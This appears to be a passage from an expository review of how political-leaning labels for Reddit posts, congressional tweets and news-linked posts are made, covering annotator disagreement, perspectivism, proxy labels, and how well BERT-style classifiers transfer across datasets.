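The posts came from 12 left-wing and 12 right-wing subreddits and dated from May to September 2019. Shen and Rosé gave each author a provisional label so that they could pair a left-leaning author with a right-leaning one. They identified other subreddits that shared unusually many users with the left-wing or right-wing ones, then labelled authors by where they posted.

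These behaviour labels are proxies and can be wrong, because people also post in communities they disagree with. One of the right-wing subreddits was r/AskTrumpSupporters, whose name suggests that outsiders go there to ask questions. Shen and Rosé use the labels for comparison and don't claim that they are correct.

Workers had instructions to look for three kinds of clue: the author's attitude ("I trust Bernie"), whether the author treated a group as outsiders ("Listen to the Dems"), and jargon such as "GEOTUS", a "God-Emperor" abbreviation Trump's supporters used for him.

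Each worker judged 18 main pairs, mixed with eight easier screening pairs. The researchers had picked 65 screening pairs by hand for their explicit or extreme opinions. They dropped 22 of the 180 workers for getting fewer than 75 percent of their screening pairs right. This left 158 annotators and an average of about 4.5 judgements for each of the 630 main pairs.

Annotators agreed more on the easy screening pairs (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73) than on the main pairs (0.39). If both answers were equally common, these values mean that two annotators agreed on about 87 percent of the screening pairs and 69 percent of the main pairs.

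### Agreement within each group

| Annotators | Number | Alpha, main pairs | Judgements that matched the behaviour labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 89 | 0.43 | 70.1% |
| Centre | 26 | 0.33 | 65.4% |
| Right | 43 | 0.37 | 67.3% |
| Follow election news | 126 | 0.39 | 69.2% |
| Rarely follow it | 32 | 0.34 | 65.8% |
| Reddit users who know its political subreddits | 86 | 0.39 | 69.0% |
| Other Reddit users | 28 | 0.43 | 66.9% |
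| Not Reddit users | 44 | 0.36 | 68.7% |
| Everyone | 158 | 0.39 | 68.5% |

Shen and Rosé point out that agreement was lowest among people in the centre, people who rarely read political news and people who didn't use Reddit. They conclude that familiarity with how people discuss politics on the site may make judgements more consistent.

The evidence for this is weak. The gaps are small, and the Reddit users who knew the political subreddits agreed less than those who didn't. People who never used Reddit matched the behaviour labels as often as people who did.

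Annotators who shared a political side were also little more likely to agree. The majority answer among left-leaning annotators differed from the majority answer among right-leaning ones on 28 percent of the pairs, the largest gap between any two groups. But each pair had so few judgements that the right-leaning "majority" was often one person. Any two annotators picked at random would have disagreed on about 31 percent of the pairs, so most of the disagreement was between individuals, whatever their politics.

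Annotators' politics did seem to matter for posts that explicitly abused an opponent. In pairs about prominent subjects on which left and right had disagreed, Shen and Rosé found that annotators were less likely to attribute such abuse to their own side. Right-leaning annotators, for instance, were less likely than liberals to think that a post calling Joe Biden a "pedophile" came from the right. The researchers suggest this is due to social desirability bias, the wish to appear in a good light, which here would extend to one's political allies. They give no figure for the size of the effect.

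If the effect is real, the make-up of the annotator pool can change the labels. This pool had about twice as many people on the left as on the right, so its majority vote would attribute abuse of Democrats to the right more readily than a balanced pool's would. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat abusive language itself as a sign of right-wing politics.

### Why a model matched behaviour better than readers

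Shen and Rosé then gave the same pairs to a BERT-based model that had been further trained on text from the 24 subreddits. Its F1 was 69.3 out of 100 against the behaviour labels but 56.8 against the annotators' majority answers, a little better than guessing.

One explanation is that the human labels are noisy. Careless or uncertain answers follow no pattern, so no model can predict them. To check this, the researchers kept only the 459 pairs on which at least 75 percent of annotators agreed. If noise were the main problem, the score against human labels should have risen sharply, but it rose only to 58.6, while the score against behaviour labels was 70.2.

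The check is weaker than it looks, because a few people can easily agree by chance. If four annotators guessed at random, at least three would give the same answer on 62.5 percent of pairs, and if five guessed, at least four would agree on 37.5 percent. The high-agreement set therefore probably still contains a good deal of noise.

The other explanation is that behaviour labels contain information that readers can't see in a post. Users of a subreddit share habits of phrasing, and a model trained on their text can learn these even when they have nothing to do with politics, much as BERT learned to recognise news publishers. A person who reads two isolated posts is unlikely to notice such habits, but may have knowledge about the politicians that the model lacks.

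A rough calculation supports this. Individual annotators matched the behaviour labels on 68.5 percent of pairs, and the model did about equally well. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would give the same answer whenever both were right or both were wrong:

$$0.69 \times 0.685 + 0.31 \times 0.315 \approx 0.57$$

This is almost exactly the model's score against the human labels, if F1 is treated as accuracy, which is a reasonable approximation when there are two equally common answers. The model and the annotators seem to have used largely different clues.

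The human labels record how annotators read a post, and the behaviour labels record where its author spends time, so neither directly measures what the author believed. A researcher could find out which is closer by asking a sample of authors to describe their own politics.

### Knowing the language of a community

When annotators judge posts containing terms like "GEOTUS", knowing the community's language may matter as much as knowing political science. A regular on a pro-Trump forum would recognise the term, but someone with a doctorate in political theory may never have seen it. Shen and Rosé recommend recruiting annotators who are familiar with the source of the texts. They didn't ask about political science training, so their study can't show which kind of knowledge helps more.

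Evidence from other subjects supports this. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), cites a finding by Patton and colleagues that community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The insiders are more likely to know whether a phrase is a threat or a joke, though the finding doesn't prove that they are right. A sensible test for annotators of political posts would therefore cover slang and irony from the forums in question as well as parties and policies.

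### A party's name can change the label

Background knowledge can also mislead. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders the same 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party names and randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the radical-right Freedom Party or no party. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another might read the same sentence with "Social Democrats" in place of "Greens". The coders classified each statement as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear towards immigration.

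Because the party names were assigned at random, any consistent difference between the versions must come from the name. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, reanalysed the 2,000 codings. The Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more favourable code by about 3.3, and the Freedom Party's name cut them by about 60 percent. The original paper's abstract gives the opposite direction for the Freedom Party, apparently by mistake. The two centrist parties' names had no detectable effect. In the original estimates, the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" code by 22 percentage points, almost entirely by reducing the probability of a "neutral" one.

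Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's results suggest that coders rely on the party name when a statement is ambiguous. This is reasonable if the aim is to guess what the party wants, because a phrase like "a modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, and the speaker's identity is the best clue. But if researchers want to know whether a party has changed its position, the coders' prior beliefs about the party will hide part of the change. A classifier trained on such labels may also learn to rely on party names instead of policies.

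Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, and found effects in the same directions, including for the centrist parties. In the analysis most like the original, the Greens' name raised the probability of "positive" by 46 points, and they conclude from this that the models were more easily swayed than people. Without adjustments for individual statements, the increase was only 14 points, so the comparison with people is uncertain.

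*Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding the party's name helped only a little. About 2,000 people in each of two countries, the Netherlands and the United States, read either a clear sentence, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", or a vague one, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". For half of them, an X replaced the party. With vague sentences, 85 percent inferred a stance when they saw the party, and 80 percent did when they saw the X.

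Nearly all annotators labelled clear sentences correctly, and those far from the party politically did no worse than its sympathisers. Annotators who knew more about politics were correct more often in the Netherlands but less often in the United States. Informed annotators may label a vague sentence by what they know the party means, even though the instructions ask only for what the sentence states.

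The effect of annotators' politics seems to depend on the task. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that gender and political identity were both associated with significantly different labels for American images and Dutch texts. Asking annotators about their politics takes each person a few seconds and at least lets a project check whether those politics matter for its own texts.

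### One correct label or several?

Like the PopBERT researchers, supporters of perspectivism object to settling disagreements by majority vote. They want to keep the individual answers. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak version of perspectivism, which collects many opinions before combining them, from a strong one, which keeps them all through training and testing.

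Basile and colleagues' best argument is that a majority vote can present the opinion of the larger group as an objective fact. For example, if left-wing and right-wing annotators attribute an abusive Reddit post to different sides, the "correct" label depends on how many of each the researcher happened to recruit. Basile and colleagues add that on difficult material the real experts may be a minority, so a vote can discard the best answer.

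The best argument for a single label is that every text should be measured by the same standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) regard both approaches as legitimate but test how much a written standard can achieve. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

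| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this is hateful? | 74% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (short definition only) | 73% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guidelines) | 94% | 0.78 |

The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence for the effect of instructions than a comparison of students with crowds. A short definition didn't reduce disagreement, but detailed guidelines removed most of it. The guidelines also make the chosen standard public, so critics can see exactly what they disagree with, though the standard may still be wrong.

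Critics of perspectivism also doubt that most disagreement reflects a point of view. In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) argues that perspectivism confuses an annotator's sincerity with truth, and that labels may vary because the work is tedious and badly paid. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. If the Reddit annotators were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement would have nothing to do with politics. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels for 500 items and then judged whether their own and one another's explanations were valid. This often revealed errors among what had looked like legitimate differences.

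Someone building a classifier that assumes each text has one correct label should write down the exact claim and the rules for borderline cases, train the annotators, and treat each disagreement as a misreading of the rules or a gap in them. A perspectivist builder should recruit people with varied politics, record who gave which label, and leave disagreements unresolved. Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators per text when there are two possible labels, far more than most projects can afford.

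The perspectivist's model also needs a different last step. In one common design, all annotators share the encoder and its vector $h$, but each annotator $j$ has a separate classification layer:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}(W_j h + b_j)$$

During training, the loss includes only the annotators who labelled the text. The trained model can then predict how every annotator would label a text, including annotators who never saw it. A researcher can average the predictions for left-leaning and right-leaning annotators separately and weight the two groups equally, whatever their numbers in the original pool. With only 18 main judgements per person, as in the Reddit study, a full layer for each annotator would have far too little data. Xu and Jurgens describe an alternative that represents each person as a vector in a shared space, which works better with sparse labels.

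*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which such models matched and sometimes outperformed majority-vote models. The improvements often came more from learning the habits of individual annotators than from learning those of demographic groups, so it is risky to assume that all conservatives will label a post alike.

Perspectivism may still fail the people it is meant to protect. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. Presumably some of these annotators held unusual views and others were careless, but the result can't distinguish the two groups.

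Van der Velden and colleagues base the choice on what is being studied. A study of what authors or news outlets express needs one definition and annotators trained to apply it, while a study of how audiences understand a text needs the audiences' differing answers. By this rule, a classifier that records whether a chatbot agreed with a statement should use a single standard, and one that predicts whether voters will find the chatbot biased should keep left-wing and right-wing judgements separate. In both cases the builder can easily save every annotator's original labels, and can ask each person to relabel a few texts some weeks later to see how many of the disagreements come from people changing their minds.

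## Tweets labelled by their author's party

Researchers don't need annotators to label congressional tweets by their author's party, because every member's party is on record. Shen and Rosé, by contrast, needed 158 people to judge 630 pairs of Reddit posts. For *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications* (2025), Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues collected about 4.7 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. At 40 an hour, the pace of the students who labelled BABE, one person would need about 117,000 hours to label them all.

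Ordinary users have no party on record. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that infer a user's party from the accounts they follow, the posts they retweet, the news sites they link to, their hashtags or the words in their profile. These methods assume that people mostly follow and repeat others who share their politics. For many years Twitter, now called X, made its posts easy for researchers to download, but Pelrine and colleagues warned that this access had become uncertain.

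### What a model learns from a festival

If a Republican legislator tweets, "Great to see so many families at the Millbrook apple festival today!", a dataset labelled by party would count the tweet as "right", and the same words from a Democrat as "left". Even political tweets can express views that members of both parties hold. A dataset of senators' tweets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, labels tweets by party and includes one in which the Democrat Ron Wyden opposes weakening encryption, a position some Republicans share.

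With party labels, the model learns to estimate the probability that a Republican wrote the text $x$:

$$p(x) = P(\text{author is Republican} \mid x)$$

If both parties tweet about festivals equally often, the model learns that mentioning one doesn't help predict the author's party, and these tweets do little harm. But if "county fair" appears in 3,000 tweets by Republicans and 1,000 by Democrats, because Republicans represent more rural districts, the model should give a tweet with this phrase a 75 percent chance of being Republican. That estimate is correct for tweets by members of Congress, but it isn't evidence that enjoying a county fair is right-wing.

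Many congressional tweets are hardly political. Kistner and colleagues sorted the tweets by purpose, such as taking a position, claiming credit for legislation or attacking the other party. About 29 percent fitted none of their six categories, and most of these were things like holiday wishes or praise for a constituent's achievement. Some tweets within the categories are hardly political either, such as an invitation to subscribe to a newsletter.

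### Three groups of Twitter users

By 2013, several teams had reported more than 90 percent accuracy at inferring Twitter users' politics. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, tested whether this accuracy held for ordinary users. They collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user in three groups.

The politicians were 397 US governors, senators and representatives, whose party the researchers took from official websites. The politically active group were 1,837 people whose profiles mentioned "Republican", "Democrat", "Conservative" or "Liberal". The researchers read these profiles to remove people who mentioned a side they didn't belong to, as in "Can't stand liberals!"

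The politically modest group was much harder to build, since these users talked about politics without declaring a side in their profile. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 users and looked for tweets with political hashtags that neither party's politicians strongly favoured. They avoided partisan hashtags because these would have selected the users who were easiest to classify. Their rule was imperfect. It counted a hashtag as neutral if the two parties' use counts differed by no more than 75, so a hashtag that Republicans had used 60 times and Democrats had never used would have passed.

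Five crowd workers on Mechanical Turk then read up to ten of these tweets for each of 1,500 users and labelled the user Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user stayed in the dataset if at least three workers chose the same party. The paper gives the final number of users as 262 in one place and 327 in another. Workers earned ten cents for 25 users, or up to 250 tweets, which gave them little reason to read carefully.

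The classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that separates two groups by features such as words, hashtags and mentions of other users. Cohen and Ruths trained it on nine tenths of each group and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth.

| Users | Source of the label | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
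| Politicians | official record | 91% | 51% |
| Politically active | user's own profile | 84% | 53% |
| Politically modest | crowd workers | 68% | 60% |

The abstract gives the last result as "barely 65%". Even 68 percent is poor, because 157 of the 262 modest users were labelled Democrats, so a program that always answered "Democrat" would have scored only eight points lower.

### Testing a model on another group

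Cohen and Ruths also trained a model on each group and tested it on the others. These are their results, with the models' accuracy on their own group on the diagonal:

| | Politicians | Active | Modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Active | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The paper does not state whether the rows or the columns are the training groups. If the rows are, a model trained on politicians correctly classified 66 percent of modest users, almost as many as one trained on modest users did. If the columns are, it correctly classified only 54 percent, which is worse than labelling every user a Democrat. Under either reading, the accuracy of the models trained on politicians and on active users fell by at least 12 percentage points when they were tested on another group.

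The paper's text describes worse results than its table shows. The introduction gives an accuracy of 11 percent for a model trained on politicians and tested on modest users, and a later passage calls the transferred models worse than random, but no figure in the table is below 54 percent. A model with 11 percent accuracy would also be useful, because reversing every answer would make it 89 percent accurate.

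### Why vocal users are easy to classify

Cohen and Ruths attribute the fall in accuracy to how earlier researchers chose their test users. Those researchers needed people whose politics they could establish, so they picked politicians and people who had declared a side. Such people also write in a more partisan way, which makes them easier to classify. Hashtags that strongly separated the parties appeared in 44 percent of politicians' tweets, 32 percent of active users' and 24 percent of modest users'. The topics that Republicans and Democrats discussed overlapped by 37 percent among politicians but 61 percent among modest users.

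Later work supports this explanation. Pablo Barberá's method, which infers party from the accounts a user follows, was 78 percent accurate on about 42,000 people with party registration records. It was 96 percent accurate when Pelrine and colleagues tested it on users who had party words in their profiles and were active in many ways.

Selection may not explain the whole fall, though. The modest group was also the smallest, which gave the model less to learn from, and its labels came from hurried crowd workers. Suppose the model was right about 84 percent of modest users, its score for active users, but only 76 percent of the crowd's labels were correct. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, the same calculation as for the Reddit posts gives a measured accuracy of

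$$0.84 \times 0.76 + 0.16 \times 0.24 \approx 0.68$$

Mislabelling about a quarter of the modest users could therefore have caused the same drop, even if these users were no harder to classify. The crowd probably made fewer errors than that, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the study has no check on the crowd's labels that could rule this out.

Pelrine and colleagues found that models lost much less accuracy when they moved from politicians to the public. Two political science graduate students labelled 2,000 users from their profiles, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, and a third settled the disagreements. A method that passes party labels along retweet links classified 95.7 percent of the public correctly when trained on politicians and 97.9 percent when trained on other members of the public. With mentions instead of retweets, accuracy fell from 92 to 58 percent,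 perhaps because people often mention opponents to attack them.

However, all their users had a word such as "conservative" or "liberal" in their profile, so they resemble Cohen and Ruths's politically active group. The results show that retweets are a good clue to the party of people who state their politics publicly, but not whether the same is true of politically modest users.

### Ninety percent on tweets from Congress

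Newer models are better at classifying single tweets. In *A Two-Step Method for Classifying Political Partisanship Using Deep Learning Models*, Hu trained two models on 2.5 million tweets by 825 members of Congress. The better one, a fine-tuned BERT, identified the author's party from a single tweet with 89.5 percent accuracy. According to its description on AlphaNeural, a site that lists AI models, it has two possible outputs, Democratic and Republican. It therefore assigns a party even to a nonpolitical tweet, such as one about an apple festival.

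The score shows that congressional tweets contain a lot of information about their authors' party, some of it probably not political. A rough reading of Kistner and colleagues' categories might suggest that 29 percent of the tweets give no clue to party. If so, a model that guessed on those and classified all the others correctly would score 85.5 percent. Hu's model scored higher, so it probably used cues in some tweets without political content, such as the name of a town or a member's habits of phrasing.

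Each of the 825 members wrote about 3,000 of the tweets. If tweets by the same member appear in both the training and the test data, a model can gain accuracy by recognising the member, as BERT did with news publishers. A stricter test would use only tweets by members whose tweets are not in the training data.

Hu then combined the model's outputs across each user's tweets to identify the party of users who were not politicians. Accuracy was 94.9 percent with 50 tweets per user and 96.6 percent with 200. This is good evidence that the model detects something politicians share with other partisans, but the figures measure accuracy on users rather than individual tweets. As with manifesto sentences, random mistakes about single texts largely cancel out when many are combined, so a model can reliably identify a person's party while misjudging many of their posts.

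The score also does not show that the model can tell a moderate from a radical. Kistner and colleagues tested this with their own score, which they calculated from the words that each party favours. Across all members of Congress, it correlated at 0.91 with positions estimated from votes, but most of that correlation comes from the difference between the parties. Among members of the same party, it correlated at 0.22 to 0.49 with four other measures of their positions, which were based on votes, donations, website statements and support for the president. Those measures often disagreed with one another too, so the lower correlations do not necessarily mean that the text score is wrong.

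Kistner and colleagues call their measure partisanship instead of ideology because it is meant to include phrases such as "crooked Hillary", which express hostility to an opponent but no position on policy. This helps in a study of party conflict, but a study of whether texts favour higher taxes would need different labels.

### Posts labelled by the news they share

Kamal, Little and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Political Orientation of Social Media Posts*, compared rule-based labels with those of a political scientist. They used 289,738 tweets and about 1.4 million posts from Gab, a social network whose users mostly support the far right. Every post linked to a news site.

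One of their rules gives a post the AllSides rating of the site it links to. The other does the same, but switches left to right or right to left if the post's wording is negative, on the assumption that the poster disliked the article.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Total matches, out of 161 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News site's rating | 49 | 41 | 61 | 151 (94%) |
| Rating adjusted for tone | 25 | 41 | 17 | 83 (52%) |

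The adjustment fails because a comment's tone does not reliably show whether its author agrees with the article. Someone who shares a Guardian article about a Trump policy with the comment "This is a disgrace" most likely agrees with the article and is angry at Trump, but the rule would label that post right-wing.

The simpler rule's 94 percent is weaker support for proxy labels than it looks, because the expert's labels depended on the leaning of the news site each tweet linked to. If a tweet agreed with the site's leaning, the expert gave it that leaning, and otherwise the opposite one. Tweets that linked to centrist sites were labelled "centre" whatever their content, so all 41 of those matches were guaranteed. Without them, the simpler rule matched 110 of 120 tweets, or 92 percent, and the adjusted rule matched 42, or 35 percent.

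The comparison therefore measured how often people share articles from sites they agree with, which was about nine times in ten. That figure is useful, but a tweet that merely repeats a headline from a left-leaning site would still count as left-wing. The study also used only one expert, a co-author, so nobody knows how far a second political scientist would have agreed.

The team then fine-tuned BERT on the labels from the simpler rule. The model was 76 percent accurate on Twitter and 99 percent accurate on Gab. The expert had not checked any Gab posts, and the test labels also came from the rule, so the 99 percent measures only how well BERT reproduced the rule.

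### MITweet: people label twelve facets of ideology

In *Ideology Takes Multiple Looks* (2023), Liu, Luo and colleagues object to both proxy labels and a single left-right label. Their dataset, MITweet, contains 12,594 English tweets on 14 controversial topics, including abortion, Black Lives Matter and the war in Ukraine. People read every tweet and labelled it on twelve facets of ideology, such as economic equality, military force and the relation of church and state.

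The 56 annotators included graduate students of public management, social science and communications. They were better educated in related subjects than most crowdworkers, though the paper does not mention political science degrees. They trained in several rounds of trial labelling, discussing common disagreements after each, until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.75. Before the annotators labelled each topic, the team explained its background and showed them examples.

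Three annotators read each tweet. They first decided which facets it concerned, then labelled it left, centre or right on each. A tweet that only reported news counted as unrelated, not as centre. The team discarded a tweet if the annotators chose three different positions on a facet, or if only two found the facet relevant and disagreed about the direction. This removed 26 percent of the tweets.

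Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.83 over the facets, far above the 0.39 for Reddit posts, but this average may overstate agreement. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated alpha before or after discarding the disputed tweets, and calculating it afterwards would raise it. Agreement was also highest on some of the rarest facets. "Cultural value" concerned 154 tweets and had an alpha of 0.93, while "justice orientation" concerned 3,452 and had 0.69. Weighted by the number of tweets per facet, the average is about 0.78, which is still good.

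High agreement does not show that the scheme is sensible. The scheme treats support for individual rights as right-wing, so a tweet defending abortion rights can count as left-wing on "ethical pursuit" and right-wing on "personal right". On "personal right", 88 percent of the Black Lives Matter tweets counted as right-wing. Adding up the facets to get one left-right score would give strange results. *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right* (2026) argues that even several dimensions are too coarse for many tweets, and that some posts about race, for example, are better understood as expressions of particular ideologies about race.

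### How models did on MITweet

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet, a model pretrained on 850 million English tweets. They trained the models on two tasks, finding the facets a tweet concerned and classifying its position on those facets.

| | Relevant facets, macro F1 | Position, macro F1 | Position, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.6 | 41.7 | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | 56.9 | 42.8 | 75.6% |
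| BERTweet | 57.5 | 42.3 | 75.1% |
| BERTweet with typical words for each facet | – | 42.7 | 76.4% |

One answer dominates on most facets, so a program that always gave the most common answer for each facet would be right about 72 percent of the time across the dataset. An accuracy of 76 percent is only slightly better. That program's macro F1 would be only about 25, however, so the models did learn something about the less common positions. The church-and-state facet had just 68 tweets in the whole dataset, too few for a model to learn much.

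In a later paper, *Encoding Hierarchical Schema via Concept Flow for Multifaceted Ideology Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the model written definitions of the facets and positions. Macro F1 for position rose to 47.3 and accuracy to 78.6 percent, so the task was evidently still not easy, even with careful human labels.

### Is the text or the label to blame?

BERTweet was pretrained on tweets using RoBERTa's training procedure, so comparing the two models is a fair test of whether pretraining on tweets helps. On MITweet, their macro F1 scores differed by less than one point when they were given the same input. Unfamiliar hashtags and abbreviations therefore seem to account for little of the error.

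Kistner and colleagues provide further evidence that models can classify tweets well. Researchers with doctoral-level training labelled about 43,000 messages by purpose, and the team fine-tuned BERTweet on them. Depending on the category, its macro F1 was 0.83 to 0.95 for tweets and 0.77 to 0.93 for email newsletter sentences. Tweets were, if anything, slightly easier to classify than newsletters when the question was clear and people had labelled the examples. But politicians wrote these tweets to be understood by voters.

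Missing context is a bigger problem than slang. BERTweet's F1 for recognising tweets on "social development" (support for radical or gradual change) was 44, compared with 86 for tweets on military force, though MITweet has about as many of each. Liu and colleagues found that many of the social development tweets made their point through metaphor. In one, the writer imagines a future student asking why people who knew so much about Russia's coming invasion of Ukraine did little more "than take notes for history". A party label would not help a model understand this tweet, and a human label would help only if the annotator had understood it.

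Party labels cause a different problem, which a larger dataset or a better model can't fix. A model trained on them learns to recognise Republicans and Democrats by any means, including place names and style, and these predictions count as correct in testing. This is the greater weakness for a study of tweets' political content, because researchers can miss it when the score is high, but it may not matter at all for a study of which party a user supports.

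No study described here trains models on both party labels and human labels for the same tweets, so nobody can say what percentage of the errors comes from the type of text and what percentage from using party as a proxy for stance. An experiment could take several thousand tweets and speeches by the same legislators, label them all by party, and have annotators label their positions without seeing the author. Researchers could then train one model on each combination of text type and label type, and test every model against the judgements of a separate group of annotators. They could estimate the effect of the text by comparing the accuracy of models trained on tweets and speeches, and the effect of the proxy by comparing models trained on party labels and human labels.

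## Classifiers tested on text unlike their training data

Researchers tested most of the classifiers described so far on texts much like their training data. People who download a finished classifier often want to use it on other kinds of text, such as newsletters or a chatbot's answers. Researchers can measure how well that works by training a model on one kind of text and testing it on another. The labels usually change along with the text, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy, but a few studies changed mainly one of the two.

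### Twelve datasets of American politics

Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, searched three public repositories for the word "politic" and found twelve datasets with left-right labels. All are in English and about the United States.

| Text | Datasets | Source of the labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 7 | AllSides | 66 to 1,084 |
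| Tweets by Democrats and Republicans | 1 | author's party | 18 |
| Party platforms | 1 | party | 60 |
| Podcast episode descriptions | 1 | podcast's known leaning | 101 |
| Statements written by GPT-4 | 2 | GPT-4 | 11 and 62 |

Seven of the datasets have the labels left, centre and right, and five have only left and right. None has labels from political scientists.

In five of the seven news datasets, each article's label is its outlet's rating. A model that detects political text classified only a third of the articles in one of these datasets as political, and when Volf and Simko read some of the rest, they found that the model was mostly right. They removed the articles that the model was most confident were not political, all of which had been labelled left, centre or right.

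### Training on one dataset

For their first test, Volf and Simko fine-tuned a model on up to 2,000 texts from a single dataset. They tested it on other texts from the same dataset and then on the other eleven datasets. They repeated this for every dataset with four models. These are the average F1 scores out of 100:

| | Three labels, same dataset | Three labels, other datasets | Two labels, same dataset | Two labels, other datasets |
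|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.3 | 37.9 | 86.1 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 36.1 | 87.2 | 51.9 |
| DeBERTa | 73.5 | 38.9 | 80.9 | 49.4 |
| POLITICS | 81.1 | 46.4 | 88.0 | 62.8 |

Random guessing between two equally common labels scores 50, so BERT trained on two labels did no better on other datasets than a coin toss. Guessing among three labels scores 33 on a dataset that contains all three. On a dataset without centre texts, a model that guesses among three labels finds a third of the left-wing texts, and half of its "left" answers are correct. Its F1 for "left" is therefore

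$$\frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.33}{0.50 + 0.33} \approx 0.40$$

and its F1 for "right" is the same. A model trained on three labels faced six other datasets with three labels and five with two. If the scores for the latter average only left and right, guessing would give about 36 overall. BERT's 37.9 is barely above that.

Volf and Simko also tested nine ready-made models. One, trained on the very short GPT-4 statements, scored 82 on such statements but only 16 to 23 on the six news datasets with three labels. A model that gives every text the same label scores 17, so this one probably gave nearly all the articles the same label.

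POLITICS, the version of RoBERTa further trained on news, was the only model in the table that did clearly better than guessing on other datasets. The researchers who built it also compiled one of the twelve datasets, so its pretraining probably included some of the test articles, which may explain part of its lead.

### Training on all datasets but one

In the second test, Volf and Simko trained each model on a mixture of nine datasets and tested it on a tenth. They excluded two news datasets that shared thousands of articles with each other and with a third. BERT averaged 75.9 on the datasets in the mixture and 49.4 on the one left out. A large version of DeBERTa, trained on up to 10,000 texts from each dataset, did best on left-out data, averaging 66.2 there and 75.4 on the datasets in the mixture.

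The figure of 66.2 combines results from two kinds of left-out dataset. The large DeBERTa averaged 82.3 on those with two labels but only 50.1 on those with three. POLITICS, trained on the same amount of data, did worse on two labels (74.1) but better on three (54.1), so the choice between them depends on whether a study needs a centre category.

These scores on left-out datasets are probably all too high. During training, Volf and Simko saved several versions of each model and kept the one that did best on a sample from the left-out dataset. Someone with new, unlabelled text could not choose a version this way. Volf and Simko also adjusted the training settings of the two best models to improve their scores on one of the left-out news datasets.

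Mixing datasets evidently helps, but the mixtures also contained many more texts than the single datasets did, so diversity may explain only part of the improvement.

The same method worked much better for deciding whether a text is political at all. BERT's F1 was 97.6 on familiar datasets and 93.3 on left-out ones. The task was easier, since many of the non-political texts were recipes, film summaries and product reviews. Still, the result shows that a BERT-style model can classify unfamiliar kinds of writing well when the label means roughly the same thing everywhere.

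### Do models trained on tweets transfer worse?

The five datasets with two labels allow a rough test of whether models trained on social media are less reliable than others, as people often assume, because one of the five consists of tweets. The last column of the table gives results for the reverse case, in which BERT was trained on the nine other datasets and tested on the one named.

| Dataset | BERT trained here, tested here | BERT trained here, tested elsewhere | Average of four models trained here, tested elsewhere | BERT trained elsewhere, tested here |
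|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 71.6 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 statements | 99.0 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 73.5 |
| News | 83.7 | 49.2 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Party platforms | 76.6 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 59.6 |
| Podcast descriptions | 99.5 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 61.8 |

When BERT was trained on tweets, it had its lowest score on text like its training data and its highest on other kinds of text. RoBERTa also scored highest on other datasets when trained on tweets. But the lead is small, and it disappears with other models. DeBERTa transferred best when trained on the GPT-4 statements, and the POLITICS model when trained on news, with tweets a close second. A score of 54.6 is also poor, since guessing would give 50.

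One of the ready-made models had been trained by its developer on part of the same tweets. It scored 74 on tweets and averaged about 62 on the other eleven datasets. A model trained on GPT-4 statements scored 99 on those statements and averaged about 52 elsewhere. These results therefore show no sign that training on tweets makes a model transfer worse than training on other text.

The last column may explain the bad reputation of social-media data. When BERT was trained on other material, it scored lowest of the five datasets on tweets, and its 41.0 is about what guessing among three labels would produce. Even the large DeBERTa scored lowest on tweets when they were left out of its training data (71.3). A researcher who gets bad results from a news-trained model on tweets may blame social-media data in general, but those results don't show how well models trained on tweets perform.

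The near-perfect scores of 99 are suspicious. Podcast descriptions often repeat the same phrases about the host and sponsors, so BERT could probably recognise the podcast from them, much as models recognised news publishers. Tweets of 18 words contain fewer such clues, so the model may have had to learn something more general.

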